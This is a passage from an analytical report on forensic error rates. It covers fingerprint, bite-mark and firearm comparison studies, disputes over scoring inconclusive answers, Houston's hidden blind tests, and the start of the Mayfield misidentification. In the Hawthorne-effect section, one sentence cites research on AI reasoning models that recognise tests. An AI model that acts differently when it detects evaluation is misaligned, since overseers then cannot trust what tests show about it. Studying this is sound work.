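The dentists had a stronger objection to the agreement study, which was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed. They suggested that its results might reflect poor training, poor photographs or unclear criteria. If so, better training might produce more agreement, though the dentists who took the test were already certified by the board.

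### What examiners can claim after passing

PCAST judged fingerprint comparison favourably and would let an examiner report an identification, provided that the jury also heard how often examiners were wrong in tests. It wanted jurors to know that only two properly designed studies existed, that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other, and that the rate might be higher in casework because the participants knew they were being tested. The 1 in 18 figure now seems a misleading measure of the risk to an innocent suspect. Jurors should also hear about the newer studies.

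An examiner cannot claim to be infallible or completely certain. According to the National Academies, the official note to the 2023 version of Rule 702 also warns experts who use subjective methods against claiming "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". A good overall test result does not show that any one examiner is competent. In the Miami-Dade study, two of the 109 examiners made five of the seven errors that did not look clerical. Certification made little difference to the overall error rate, which was 2.8 percent for certified examiners and 3.2 percent for the rest. The study included inconclusive answers when calculating these rates.

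An examiner also cannot claim that a second opinion makes an error practically impossible. The Department of Justice suggested to PCAST that two examiners' error rates could be multiplied, so that two examiners with a rate of 1 in 604 would both be wrong only once in about 365,000 comparisons. PCAST objected that a difficult print may mislead both of them.

Ulery and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of identifications in their study were correct. That figure depends on the share of print pairs that came from the same finger, which was about two-thirds in the study, so an examiner should not offer it as the chance that a particular match is right.

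Suppose the other evidence gives a 1 percent chance that the suspect left the print, and examiners have a sensitivity of 90 percent, roughly the Miami-Dade figure when inconclusive answers are excluded. An identification then raises the chance to about 74 percent if the false positive rate is 1 in 306, but to only 14 percent if the rate is 1 in 18. A bite-mark match with a false positive rate of 17 percent would raise a 1 percent chance to less than 6 percent, even if dentists never missed the real biter.

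In the Miami-Dade study, 235 of the 1,188 exclusions were wrong, or about one in five. That share is high partly because the true source was present for 70 percent of the decisions. Still, fingerprint examiners may be wrong more often when they rule out a suspect than when they identify one.

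## Controlled tests of firearm examiners and the dispute over inconclusive answers

In the FBI's fingerprint study, only about one in nine different-source answers was inconclusive, so the false positive rate changed little when PCAST left those answers out. Firearm examiners answer "inconclusive" in one-third to two-thirds of different-source comparisons. A single firearms study can yield a false positive rate below 1 percent or above 60 percent, depending on how researchers count the inconclusive answers.

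### Tests that always include the right gun

Most early firearms studies were closed-set tests, which examiners can pass by choosing the closest candidate. An examiner typically received test fires from several guns and a batch of questioned bullets or cartridge cases, and had to match each one to the gun that fired it.

PCAST grouped the studies by design, in a table reprinted in *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025). In four closed-set studies, examiners made two errors in 10,207 conclusive answers, and only 0.2 percent of all their answers were inconclusive. In the Miami-Dade firearms study, examiners had a false positive rate of 2.1 percent on items whose source was missing. That rate excludes inconclusive answers, which made up 42 percent of the total.

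The jump in inconclusive answers matters as much as the jump in errors. Examiners who could assume that a match was present almost never gave an inconclusive answer. Closed-set tests therefore hid both how often examiners wrongly match marks from different guns and how often they can't tell whether the guns were different.

Examiners can make many false identifications when they wrongly assume that a test is closed. In a small unpublished study from 2012, they did so in 21 of 53 conclusive different-source comparisons, or 40 percent, according to Dorfman and Valliant (2022) in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*. At least one examiner with over 30 years of experience admitted to having assumed that every questioned sample had a match, according to Scurich and Albright (2026) in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*.

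### The first Ames Laboratory study

The one firearms study that PCAST accepted came from Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in Iowa. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) describe it in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*. Their collaborators bought 25 new Ruger pistols of the same model and collected 800 fired cartridge cases from each. Every examiner received 15 sets, each with one questioned case and three cases test-fired from a single pistol. The questioned case came from that same pistol in five sets and from a different one in the other ten.

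No pistol appeared in more than one of an examiner's sets, so solving one set did not help with the next. The researchers did not reveal how many sets contained a match. They also asked examiners not to have a colleague check their answers, because the study was meant to measure individuals rather than laboratories. Of the 284 examiners who enrolled, 218 returned their results.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
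|---|---|---|---|
| Same pistol | 1,075 | 11 | 4 |
| Different pistols | 22 | 735 | 1,421 |

Examiners were very good at recognizing true matches. Their sensitivity was 98.6 percent, counting inconclusive answers in the denominator. The false positive rate can be any of three numbers:

- Of all 2,178 answers about different pistols, 22 were identifications, which is 1.0 percent. Baldwin and colleagues reported this figure.
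- Of the 1,443 conclusive answers, 22 is 1.5 percent, or 1 in 66. PCAST preferred this figure and calculated an upper bound of 1 in 46.
- If every inconclusive answer also counts as an error, there were 757 errors in 2,178 answers, or 35 percent.

PCAST defended the second calculation with an extreme example. Suppose a method is tested 1,000 times and produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct results. Dividing by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1 percent, although the method was wrong every time it gave an answer.

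The Ames examiners varied widely in how often they answered inconclusive. On the ten different-source sets, 96 of them never did and 45 did all ten times, giving 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Some participants told the researchers that they could not exclude a pistol when all the samples came from the same model, and many laboratories have a rule against doing so. When an examiner follows such a rule, "inconclusive" may mean that the marks did not match.

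These 45 examiners account for 450 of the comparisons in the 1.0 percent figure and none of its errors. Without them the rate is 22 in 1,728, or 1.3 percent of all answers. The five examiners who made 20 of the false identifications had only 50 different-source sets between them, so they were wrong on 40 percent of them.

PCAST's bound of 1 in 46 is probably too low because PCAST calculated it as if all answers were independent. Baldwin and colleagues used a statistical model that allows error rates to differ among examiners and got a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 2.3 percent of all answers. Counting only conclusive answers would raise the top of that range to roughly 3.4 percent, or 1 in 29, which is still below the 5 percent ceiling PCAST had suggested.

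### The later studies

PCAST had asked for a second well-designed study. Ames Laboratory and the FBI ran a much larger one, with 20,130 comparisons. They used 8,640 of these to measure accuracy and the rest to measure consistency. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues describe the study in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (2021).

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the accuracy results. The 173 examiners came from 41 states and compared both bullets and cartridge cases. To make the task hard, the researchers chose steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass, and many pistols made one after another, which might share subclass characteristics. About a third of the comparisons were true matches.

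*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate study in which 228 examiners each judged eight sets of cartridge cases. The cases came from 28 pistols that members of the public had used, half Berettas and half Hi-Points. The number of true matches varied at random from three to five, so examiners could not work out one answer by counting the others.

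| Study | Sensitivity, all answers | False positive rate, all answers | False positive rate, conclusive answers only | False positive rate if every inconclusive is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 98.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 76.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 74.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
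| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 93.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36.4% |

The first two false positive columns are fairly steady across different guns, ammunition and research teams, which is good evidence that practising examiners seldom report a false match under these conditions. The other two columns vary widely. When the FBI made the task harder, examiners answered "inconclusive" more often and so missed about a quarter of the true matches, but they did not make many more false identifications.

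Results also depended on the type of gun. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners identified 99.3 percent of true matches from Hi-Points, which leave many parallel lines, and 87.4 percent from Berettas, with inconclusive answers included in the denominator. The difference disappears if those answers are left out, because examiners almost never excluded a true match from either gun.

A few examiners again made a large share of the errors. In the FBI study, six of the 173 examiners made 33 of the 112 errors, counting wrong exclusions. About 80 percent of examiners made no errors on bullets.

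### Whether examiners agree

The FBI later sent some of the same sets back to the same examiners, and to others, without saying that the sets had been used before. Monson, Smith and Peters report in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (2023) that examiners repeated their first answer for 78.3 percent of same-source sets and 64.5 percent of different-source sets. A second examiner agreed with the first on 67.3 percent of same-source sets and 36.5 percent of different-source sets.

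These figures overstate the disagreement that would matter in court, because the study counted a move between any of AFTE's three grades of inconclusive as a change of answer. But they also show that when a gun did not fire the questioned item, the laboratory's report depends heavily on which examiner gets the case.

NIST and Noblis looked more closely at what causes such differences. For *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), Hicklin, Parks and colleagues had 49 examiners make 3,156 comparisons. It was the first study to measure accuracy on damaged bullets. Examiners gave more inconclusive answers when bullets were damaged or came from pistols with polygonal rifling, whose rounded grooves leave fewer usable marks. Results varied so much with the gun, the ammunition, the damage and the examiner that the researchers advised against quoting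 any overall rate.

This is sound advice, because an overall rate depends on the mix of samples the researchers chose. Adding pairs of bullets of different calibres, which examiners nearly always exclude, would lower the false positive rate without any change in the examiners' skill.

Noblis and NIST then convened the Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mostly of experienced firearm examiners, to decide what laboratories should do about the results. In June 2025 it published 14 unanimous recommendations. The main ones were:

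- Anyone who cites an error rate from the study should say which guns and ammunition it covers, how damaged the bullets were, and whether the denominator includes inconclusive answers.
- A second examiner should check every conclusion, including inconclusive ones, preferably without knowing the first answer. Examiners should not choose who checks their work.
- Laboratories should record how often the two examiners disagree, and look for individuals with unusual patterns of answers.
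- Examiners should photograph the marks they relied on.
- Testimony should not suggest that examiners always agree.

Only 12 percent of the study's participants worked in laboratories that always required a blind check. The case for such checks is fairly strong, since two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications and no other examiner repeated any of these errors. But only about two examiners saw each set on average, so there were few chances for a mistake to recur.

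The group also found that most of the examiners who made no errors gave more inconclusive answers and fewer correct answers than average. An examiner can therefore avoid errors partly by answering "inconclusive".

### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

The FBI researchers hold that an inconclusive answer is never an error. Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who gives one makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't contradict the truth. Marks may also be too poor for a decision because of dirt, corrosion or a barrel that marks bullets inconsistently. Forcing examiners to decide in such cases would produce more false identifications.

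The opposite position is that the gun either fired the bullet or did not, so any other answer is a failure. The statisticians Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan Vanderplas described several ways to score inconclusive answers, which Dorfman and Valliant summarize. One treats them as errors of the process, even if the examiner did nothing wrong, because a good examiner given a useless bullet has still not helped the court.

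The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that whether an "inconclusive" answer is an error depends on the evidence. It is an error if the marks clearly show that two bullets came from different guns, and it is the only correct answer if the marks are too poor to support a conclusion. This seems right in principle, but someone has to decide which marks are clear. Dror and Scurich suggested asking a panel of experts beforehand or using the participants' majority answer.

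Panels can be wrong, however. In the large palm-print study that Interpol's review covered, 45 identifications went against a consensus that the prints came from different people. Monson and colleagues point out that the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases, so scoring by majority would have counted 36 correct answers as errors.

A fourth approach is to report results under both assumptions, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies that test medical diagnostics to do when some results are unclear. For different-source comparisons in the first Ames study, the error rate would range from 1.0 percent, if every inconclusive answer counts as correct, to 35 percent, if every one counts as an error. This range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use to a juror.

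The best calculation depends on what the court wants to know. If an examiner reports an identification, the relevant measure is the ratio of sensitivity to the false positive rate. In the first Ames study, with inconclusive answers included in both denominators, an identification was about 98 times as likely when the gun was the source as when it was not. The 35 percent figure is irrelevant to this question because most of it consists of inconclusive answers, which no examiner would present to a jury as a match.

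PCAST's rates, which count only conclusive answers, would give a ratio of about 65 instead of 98. The two figures are compatible. Examiners left far fewer same-source comparisons undecided than different-source ones, so reaching any conclusion is itself mild evidence of a true match. A juror who took that evidence into account separately would arrive at 98 again.

Inconclusive answers matter a great deal in judging how well the method protects innocent gun owners, because they do not clear the gun. In different-source comparisons, examiners correctly excluded the pistol 65 percent of the time in the first Ames study, but only 34 percent of the time in the FBI's bullet tests.

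An inconclusive answer is also evidence in its own right. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners gave one for 36 percent of different-source comparisons and 6.5 percent of same-source ones. If the other evidence puts the chance that the suspect's gun was the source at 50 percent, an inconclusive answer lowers it to about 15 percent. Jurors may assume that the result means nothing, and prosecutors may not think to disclose it. How much it helps the defendant varies widely between studies, though. An inconclusive answer was 33 times as likely for different guns as for the same gun in the first Ames study, but only about twice as likely in the FBI's cartridge case comparisons.

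Nobody can make these calculations from a single error rate. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state agency that investigates complaints about crime laboratories, has proposed reporting the full table of a study's answers. This seems better than any of the competing formulas. The table shows how often examiners gave each of the three kinds of answer for same-source and different-source pairs, so each side can calculate the rate it needs, and it is harder to present the lowest rate as the only one.

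### What inconclusive answers may hide

A full table does not show whether examiners behave the same way in studies as in casework. An examiner who knows that researchers will score the answers can avoid a false identification by calling any difficult pair inconclusive. The same examiner might be more willing to declare an identification in a murder case, when a detective is waiting for a result. Dorfman and Valliant therefore call inconclusive answers "potential errors" and conclude that existing studies can only put bounds on the true error rate.

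A small shift from inconclusive answers to identifications would raise the false positive rate considerably. In the FBI's bullet comparisons, examiners gave 1,861 inconclusive answers about bullets fired from different guns. If they had called just one in 20 of those pairs identifications, the false positive rate would have risen from 0.7 to 4.0 percent of all answers. They had marked 268 of the pairs as leaning towards an identification, and calling all of those identifications would have raised the rate to 10 percent.

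A commercial proficiency test in 2023 suggests this concern is realistic. Examiners received test fires from one gun and four questioned bullets, none of which it had fired. Three of the four came from a second gun with similar features. In Scurich and Albright's counts, 19 percent of all answers about those three bullets, counting inconclusive ones, were false identifications. Excluding inconclusive answers raises the figure to 37 percent.

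AFTE appointed a committee to find out what had gone wrong. The committee ruled out a mix-up of the samples. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One believed that his laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so he reported the definite conclusion that seemed nearest, which was a false identification.

The test does not establish a general error rate of 19 percent. All the false identifications on those three bullets involved the same two guns, and an examiner who matched one bullet had reason to match the other two. The marks also varied so much from kit to kit that one laboratory that had bought two kits found only one good enough for a definite answer.

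Some evidence also suggests that examiners are just as cautious in real cases. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that examiners at Houston's crime laboratory gave inconclusive answers for 62 percent of bullet items in hidden tests.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Participants in these studies may also differ from examiners in general. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies. None had calculated in advance how many examiners and guns it needed, and none had shown that its participants, guns and ammunition were representative of casework. Almost all had missing answers and did not use suitable statistical methods to account for them.

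The statisticians Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry showed that the FBI study's volunteers were not representative of American examiners in characteristics that may affect accuracy. They also found high rates of missing answers in several large studies. If less able examiners are less likely to volunteer, or more likely to drop out, the published error rates will be too low.

Monson and colleagues reply that no evidence shows volunteers are better than other examiners. Of 256 people who expressed interest in the FBI study, 173 took part, and many of those who dropped out before starting said they lacked the time. Volunteers might take more care than usual because researchers are watching, but they might also take less because nobody's liberty is at stake. The study also left out the second examiner who would check results in most laboratories.

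These points are reasonable, but they depend on several unmeasured biases cancelling out. The researchers also compared people who withdrew early with people who stayed, and reported no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.309). That value seems to come from comparing each group's mix of false identifications and wrong exclusions, when the test should have compared how often each group was wrong. The counts do support the FBI's side, since those who left early made six errors in 345 bullet comparisons and those who stayed made 37 in 690. But no such comparison can include people who never started the study.

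In the first Ames study, 66 people enrolled but never returned their results. If ten of them had been as error-prone as the five worst participants and the other 56 had made no false identifications, the false positive rate would have been roughly 2.2 percent of all answers instead of 1.0 percent. The missing answers could plausibly double the rate, but they are unlikely to raise it to 20 or 30 percent.

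Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the flaws make all 28 studies invalid and that error rates in firearm comparison remain unknown. Nobody can state a precise error rate for casework, but the studies still provide some evidence that examiners can tell matches from non-matches. In the first Ames study, examiners reported an identification for almost every pair fired from the same gun and for about one in 100 pairs fired from different guns. No plausible pattern in who volunteered could have produced that result if the examiners had been guessing.

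The FBI researchers make the opposite mistake when they suggest that their error rates may be an upper limit for casework because the samples were so difficult. The samples were also easy in some ways. The researchers collected the fired bullets under controlled conditions, whereas a bullet from a crime scene may have passed through a wall or a person.

### Wrong exclusions

Researchers have paid less attention to the opposite error, in which an examiner excludes the gun that fired the bullet. Cuellar found that only 45 percent of the 28 studies reported rates for both kinds of error. PCAST's table of firearms studies lists only false positives.

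A wrong exclusion can incriminate an innocent person as well as free a guilty one. Suppose the police are sure that one of two pistols fired a bullet, and each is equally likely. An examiner excludes the first pistol, and the prosecutor argues that the second must have fired the bullet. In the FBI's bullet comparisons, examiners excluded 34 percent of wrong guns and 2.9 percent of right ones, counting inconclusive answers in both totals. At those rates, excluding the first pistol raises the chance that the second fired the bullet from 50 to 92 percent, even though nobody has matched the bullet to the second pistol.

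Wrong exclusions may be especially common when the ammunition differs. In the NIST and Noblis study, nearly all of them occurred when examiners compared a hollow-point bullet with a fully jacketed one from the same gun. The Bullet Black Box Working Group wants laboratories to adopt specific rules for such exclusions.

AFTE warns examiners to be cautious about excluding a gun on individual characteristics alone, since wear or damage can change the marks it leaves. That caution reduces wrong exclusions, but also makes it harder to clear someone whose gun is the same model as the murder weapon. In the NIST and Noblis study, 18 of the 49 examiners never excluded a bullet from another gun of the same make and model, even though their laboratories allowed it.

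### Measuring similarity by computer

Many of these disputes arise because "sufficient agreement" is not expressed as a number. Computed comparison would provide a number by using a scanner to record the height of the marks on metal surfaces in three dimensions and software to measure how closely two surfaces correspond.

A method called congruent matching cells compares two cartridge cases by dividing the image of one breech-face impression into small squares. Software finds the best-fitting place for each square on the other impression, then counts the squares that fit well and lie in the same arrangement on both surfaces. *Estimating error rates for firearm evidence* (Song, 2018) reports that the counts for same-source and different-source pairs were widely separated. A second test on 95 cartridge cases, from another set of pistol slides made by the same process, gave a similar result.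 Song used the counts to build a statistical model that estimates the chance of error for an individual match.

A score of this kind could also define when an inconclusive answer is justified. Dorfman and Valliant illustrate this with invented data. Researchers would score many same-source and different-source pairs from one type of gun and record how often each score occurs in each group. In their example, same-source pairs produce a score of 0.8 about 4,000 times as often as different-source pairs do, so that score is strong evidence of a match. A score of 0.535 is equally common in both groups, so it is no evidence either way. They suggest calling a result inconclusive if the score is less than eight times as common in either group as in the other, which in their example covers scores from 0.46 to 0.61.

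An examiner who called a score of 0.3 inconclusive would then be making a demonstrable mistake. When the AFTE committee measured the surfaces of some bullets from the 2023 test, most of the similarity scores between bullets from different guns were very low, yet about half of the examiners' answers were inconclusive. This suggests that examiners could have excluded some of the bullets, though a gun that marks poorly may also produce low scores for bullets it did fire.

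Computed comparison cannot yet generally replace examiners. Cuellar shows that the scores from one promising algorithm still overlap for some same-source and different-source pairs, and she expects such hard cases to be the ones that reach court. A model built on one type of pistol may not work for another, so researchers need scans from many guns of each type, including scans from worn guns and of damaged bullets. People must still choose the cut-off scores, but they can publish them in advance and apply the same ones in every case.

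## Tests hidden in ordinary casework

Examiners in the large fingerprint and firearms studies knew that researchers would score their answers. Monson and colleagues point out that laws protecting research participants meant the examiners in the FBI study had to know. But a laboratory checking its own staff can send an examiner an invented case that looks like any other and compare the answer with the truth. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is independent of the city's police, has given its firearm examiners such blind tests since December 2015.

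### Why knowing about a test matters

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from being watched. It is named after a Western Electric factory where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s, and where output supposedly rose whether the lights became brighter or dimmer. Critics have attacked those studies, and the term is now vague, according to *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*. But researchers have measured clear cases of the effect. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hospital staff's rate of proper hand cleaning was 24 percentage points higher when observers watched openly than when they watched in secret. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for a similar effect in AI models that recognize a test.

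Examiners who know they are being tested might take more care. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Report of the Ombudsperson* (2024) mentions extra time and closer scrutiny. The US Centers for Disease Control found a large effect of this kind in medical laboratories. Most scored perfectly on announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on disguised ones. They had been giving the announced samples to their most experienced staff, testing them repeatedly or sending them to another laboratory.

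An examiner might also answer "inconclusive" more often to avoid errors. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, a magazine article about the Houston tests, describes a 2022 survey in which firearm examiners said about 20 percent of their casework was inconclusive. In some studies the figure was above 50 percent. This comparison is weak because studies may include more different-source pairs than casework does.

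### How Houston builds a mock case

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the laboratory first studied how each kind of evidence normally arrived. A separate quality division, which does no casework, then began submitting test cases that arrived the same way.

For a firearms test, staff fire their own guns, guns that the police plan to destroy, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection. If they use more than one gun, they mark the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink that the examiner can't see, so they can later tell which gun fired each item. Bullets fired into a water tank are cleaner than bullets from a crime scene, so staff have also fired into other materials, including a cow's liver.

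The paperwork must also look real. Houston's police normally enter cartridge cases into a national database that links guns to crimes. Mock evidence must stay out of it, so the quality division copies the packaging but skips the entry. It reserves a real police case number that fits the current sequence, submits the request in the name of an officer who has agreed to help, and sends the evidence to the police property room. Case managers collect it from there with the other evidence. They also handle most contact with detectives, which makes it harder for an examiner to discover that no detective is working on the case. Since mid-2018 the firearms section has received about one mock case a month, or 5 percent of its output.

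Examiners know that some of their cases are tests, but not which ones. Anyone who spots a test wins a $10 gift card from the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test owes him $1. One examiner recognized a gun by its smell. Toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality division's staff began filling them in with their non-dominant hand. An examiner developing fingerprints on a crowbar objected that nobody holds a crowbar that way.

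The winners explain what gave the test away, so the staff can avoid the same flaw in later tests. The bet also provides a record of which tests examiners recognized, though it is probably incomplete, since an examiner who only suspects a test may say nothing.

### The first firearms results

Between December 2015 and June 2021, 11 examiners completed 51 mock cases and made 570 determinations, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. They made no false identifications and no wrong exclusions. Their answers on items that were fit for comparison and had a known source were as follows:

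| | Same gun: identification | Same gun: inconclusive | Different guns: exclusion | Different guns: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 83 | 109 | 13 | 59 |
| Cartridge cases | 184 | 10 | 24 | 47 |

The paper reports an inconclusive rate of 40.3 percent, but its denominator includes 29 fragments and other items that nobody could have compared. Of the 529 comparisons in the table, 225 (42.5 percent) were inconclusive. The paper also leaves out 12 inconclusive answers about bullets whose source the staff could no longer establish, because they had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

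The examiners made no errors, which is encouraging, but the test was small. With no false identifications in 143 different-source comparisons, the upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is 2.1 percent if inconclusive answers are counted. Examiners reached a conclusion in only 37 of those comparisons, and counting only those raises the bound to 7.8 percent, above PCAST's suggested ceiling of 5 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, since many comparisons came from the same case and were not independent.

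Bullets were much harder to compare than cartridge cases. With inconclusive answers counted, sensitivity was 43 percent for bullets and 95 percent for cartridge cases. Every time examiners excluded a bullet, they relied on class characteristics, so none of these comparisons would have cleared an innocent person whose gun shared those characteristics with the murder weapon.

The laboratory deliberately chose difficult cases, and the paper warns that its inconclusive rate may not match the rate in real casework. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) says that 23 percent of the comparisons involved two guns of the same class, which would be about nine-tenths of the different-source comparisons. The paper gives 51 percent, which can't be right because only about a quarter of the comparisons involved different guns.

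The laboratory's statement that it had no "unsatisfactory" results is less informative than the absence of errors, because it counted an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the firearms section's own management judged it technically sound. Staff had not consistently recorded beforehand which items they expected to be inconclusive, so they could not check that judgment against a prediction.

Each result was also the joint answer of two examiners, and the second usually saw the first one's conclusion. The tests therefore measured the laboratory's whole procedure, which earlier studies had left out, but they can't show how accurate each examiner was alone. In one case, the examiners compared two distorted bullets that had come from the same gun. The first called the comparison inconclusive and the second called it an identification. After discussing it, they reported it as inconclusive.

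### When examiners recognized the test

*Blind testing in firearms* describes the examiners as "truly blind", but they recognized some of the tests. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, they recognized 20 percent of the bullet comparisons and 18 percent of the cartridge case comparisons as tests.

This let researchers check whether recognizing a test changed examiners' answers. In *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), Scurich, Stout and colleagues found that examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognized the test, according to Undark.

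The 43.5 percent figure is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points. Given the overall inconclusive rate of 42.5 percent and the share of tests that examiners recognized, it corresponds to a rate of about 39 percent for unrecognized tests and 56 percent for recognized ones. The mix of bullets and cartridge cases can't explain much of this difference, because examiners recognized nearly the same share of each type of comparison.

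The recognized group contained about 100 comparisons, but only three of the 11 examiners had recognized any tests. If their cases were average in size, the 100 comparisons came from about ten cases. If those three examiners were more cautious than their colleagues, or if the cases they recognized happened to contain poor marks, the inconclusive rate would be higher even if recognizing a test had no effect. An experiment could separate these explanations by choosing some mock cases at random and telling the examiners that those were tests.

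Houston did not design its programme as an experiment, and Stout stresses this limitation. He told Undark that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 firearm examiners he estimates work nationwide. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that one laboratory's tests were not comparable with studies of many laboratories, and that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. Max Guyll, who led one of the large cartridge case studies, said that several problems prevented firm conclusions, but would not discuss them on the record.

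The *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, which published the paper, began investigating it after receiving complaints. The investigation was still open in March 2026, and the journal does not appear to have announced an outcome since. An open investigation does not show that the result is wrong. Even without the investigation, the data would be only modest evidence of how examiners in general behave, because they come from three examiners at one laboratory.

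### Whether the result refutes black-box studies

Itiel Dror drew a much stronger conclusion in *Black-box studies do not reflect decisions and errors in casework* (2025), a letter to the same journal. He wrote that the Houston data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as conducted so far.

This goes too far, because the data measure how often examiners decline to answer, not how often their answers are wrong. If knowing about the test raised the number of inconclusive answers in the FBI's bullet comparisons by the same 43.5 percent, examiners doing casework would have given definite answers for about 560 of the 1,861 different-source pairs that they called inconclusive in the study. If 2 percent of these extra answers were false identifications, the same share as among their other definite answers, the false positive rate would rise from 0.7 to 1.1 percent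 of all answers. If half were false identifications, the rate would rise to more than 10 percent.

Houston's results favour the lower figure, since its examiners gave 37 definite answers on pairs from different guns and none was a false identification. But 37 is a small number, and pairs that examiners would call inconclusive in an announced test are probably harder than average. Dror is right that an announced study can't by itself establish the error rate in casework, though it is still evidence of examiners' skill.

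### Results from other disciplines

Houston's laboratory hides tests in several other kinds of work. By the end of 2018, its fingerprint examiners had completed 141 blind tests and recognized four of them as tests. Its toxicologists, who measure alcohol in drivers' blood, had completed 317 by July 2018 and recognized fewer than 5 percent. The laboratory reported no unsatisfactory results in either group. The blood tests checked directly for false positives because they included 89 samples without alcohol. Calculating a false positive rate for the fingerprint tests would require a count of the comparisons between different people's prints.

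Blind tests can also reveal mistakes by the people who prepare them. One Houston drug analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that the quality division believed contained only cocaine. Further testing showed that the analyst was right. The quality division had probably contaminated the sample while preparing it.

The Dutch national police ran a smaller trial in 2015 and 2016, placing 21 test cartridge case comparisons among 779 real cases. Examiners recognized three of the tests because those requests included cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual. Someone who prepares tests for many laboratories would have to learn what is usual at each one to avoid such clues.

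### Announced tests and the cost of hiding them

Most laboratories rely on announced proficiency tests, which they need for accreditation. Pass rates can be close to perfect. In five of the six years from 2019 to 2024, every DNA analyst tested at New York City's medical examiner's office passed, and in the other year 99.3 percent did, according to NYC OCME's *Annual Report of Proficiency Test Results* (2025). High scores are not surprising, because DNA analysis is more reliable than most other methods. But a test that almost everyone passes can't show which analysts are weaker or where a method begins to fail.

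Announced tests can also be hard. In the 2023 commercial test, three bullets came from a gun of the same brand as the suspect's, and 19 percent of answers about them were false identifications. The fourth bullet came from a gun of a different brand, and only 0.4 percent of answers about it were false identifications. Both percentages are of all answers, including inconclusive ones. The company that ran the test said it was harder than intended. The results of blind tests depend just as much on the choice of samples.

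Blind testing remains uncommon. CSAFE reports that in a 2014 survey, 98 percent of forensic laboratories said they used some kind of proficiency test, but only 10 percent used blind ones, a share that had not changed in a decade. The North Carolina Department of Justice gives a more recent figure of about 26 percent for federal laboratories. PCAST had expected blind tests to be in wide use by 2021, at least in large laboratories. The Texas Forensic Science Commission says this did not happen partly because the federal government provided little money, and that a shortage of staff is a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest.

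*Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes that Houston started its programme without a large budget increase, but that it already had a separate quality division and is one of the largest crime laboratories in the country. A small laboratory may have nobody to invent cases except the people it wants to test. Some evidence also takes a lot of work to fake. Houston's staff buy a cheap mobile phone and ask acquaintances to call and text it over time to make it convincing. The laboratory also needs help from other agencies. The local sheriff's office lets it put invented fingerprint records into a regional database, but by 2019 the laboratory had not obtained similar access to the state and national DNA databases.

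Examiners may resist blind testing less than managers fear. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that few held strong views on it. Those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them significantly more favourably than other examiners did. Experience with the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories may have introduced the tests where staff were already willing.

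## Experiments on contextual bias and the Brandon Mayfield error

Examiners in Houston's blind tests are not told that a case is invented. In real cases, examiners often know more than they need to compare two samples, such as whether the suspect has confessed or what a colleague has already concluded. Contextual bias is the influence of such irrelevant information on their judgment. Confirmation bias, a related problem, is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Investigators looked for both after the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint connected to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

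### How the FBI identified the wrong man

The fullest account of the Mayfield error is in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006) and the chronology published with it. The Madrid train bombings killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent images of latent prints to the FBI through Interpol.

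Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print units, marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The search of criminal records returned 20 candidates. The fourth was a print of Mayfield's left index finger, on file because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985 on a charge later dismissed. Green concluded that it matched and, following normal practice, did not compare the rest of the list. The man who had left the print was not in the database.

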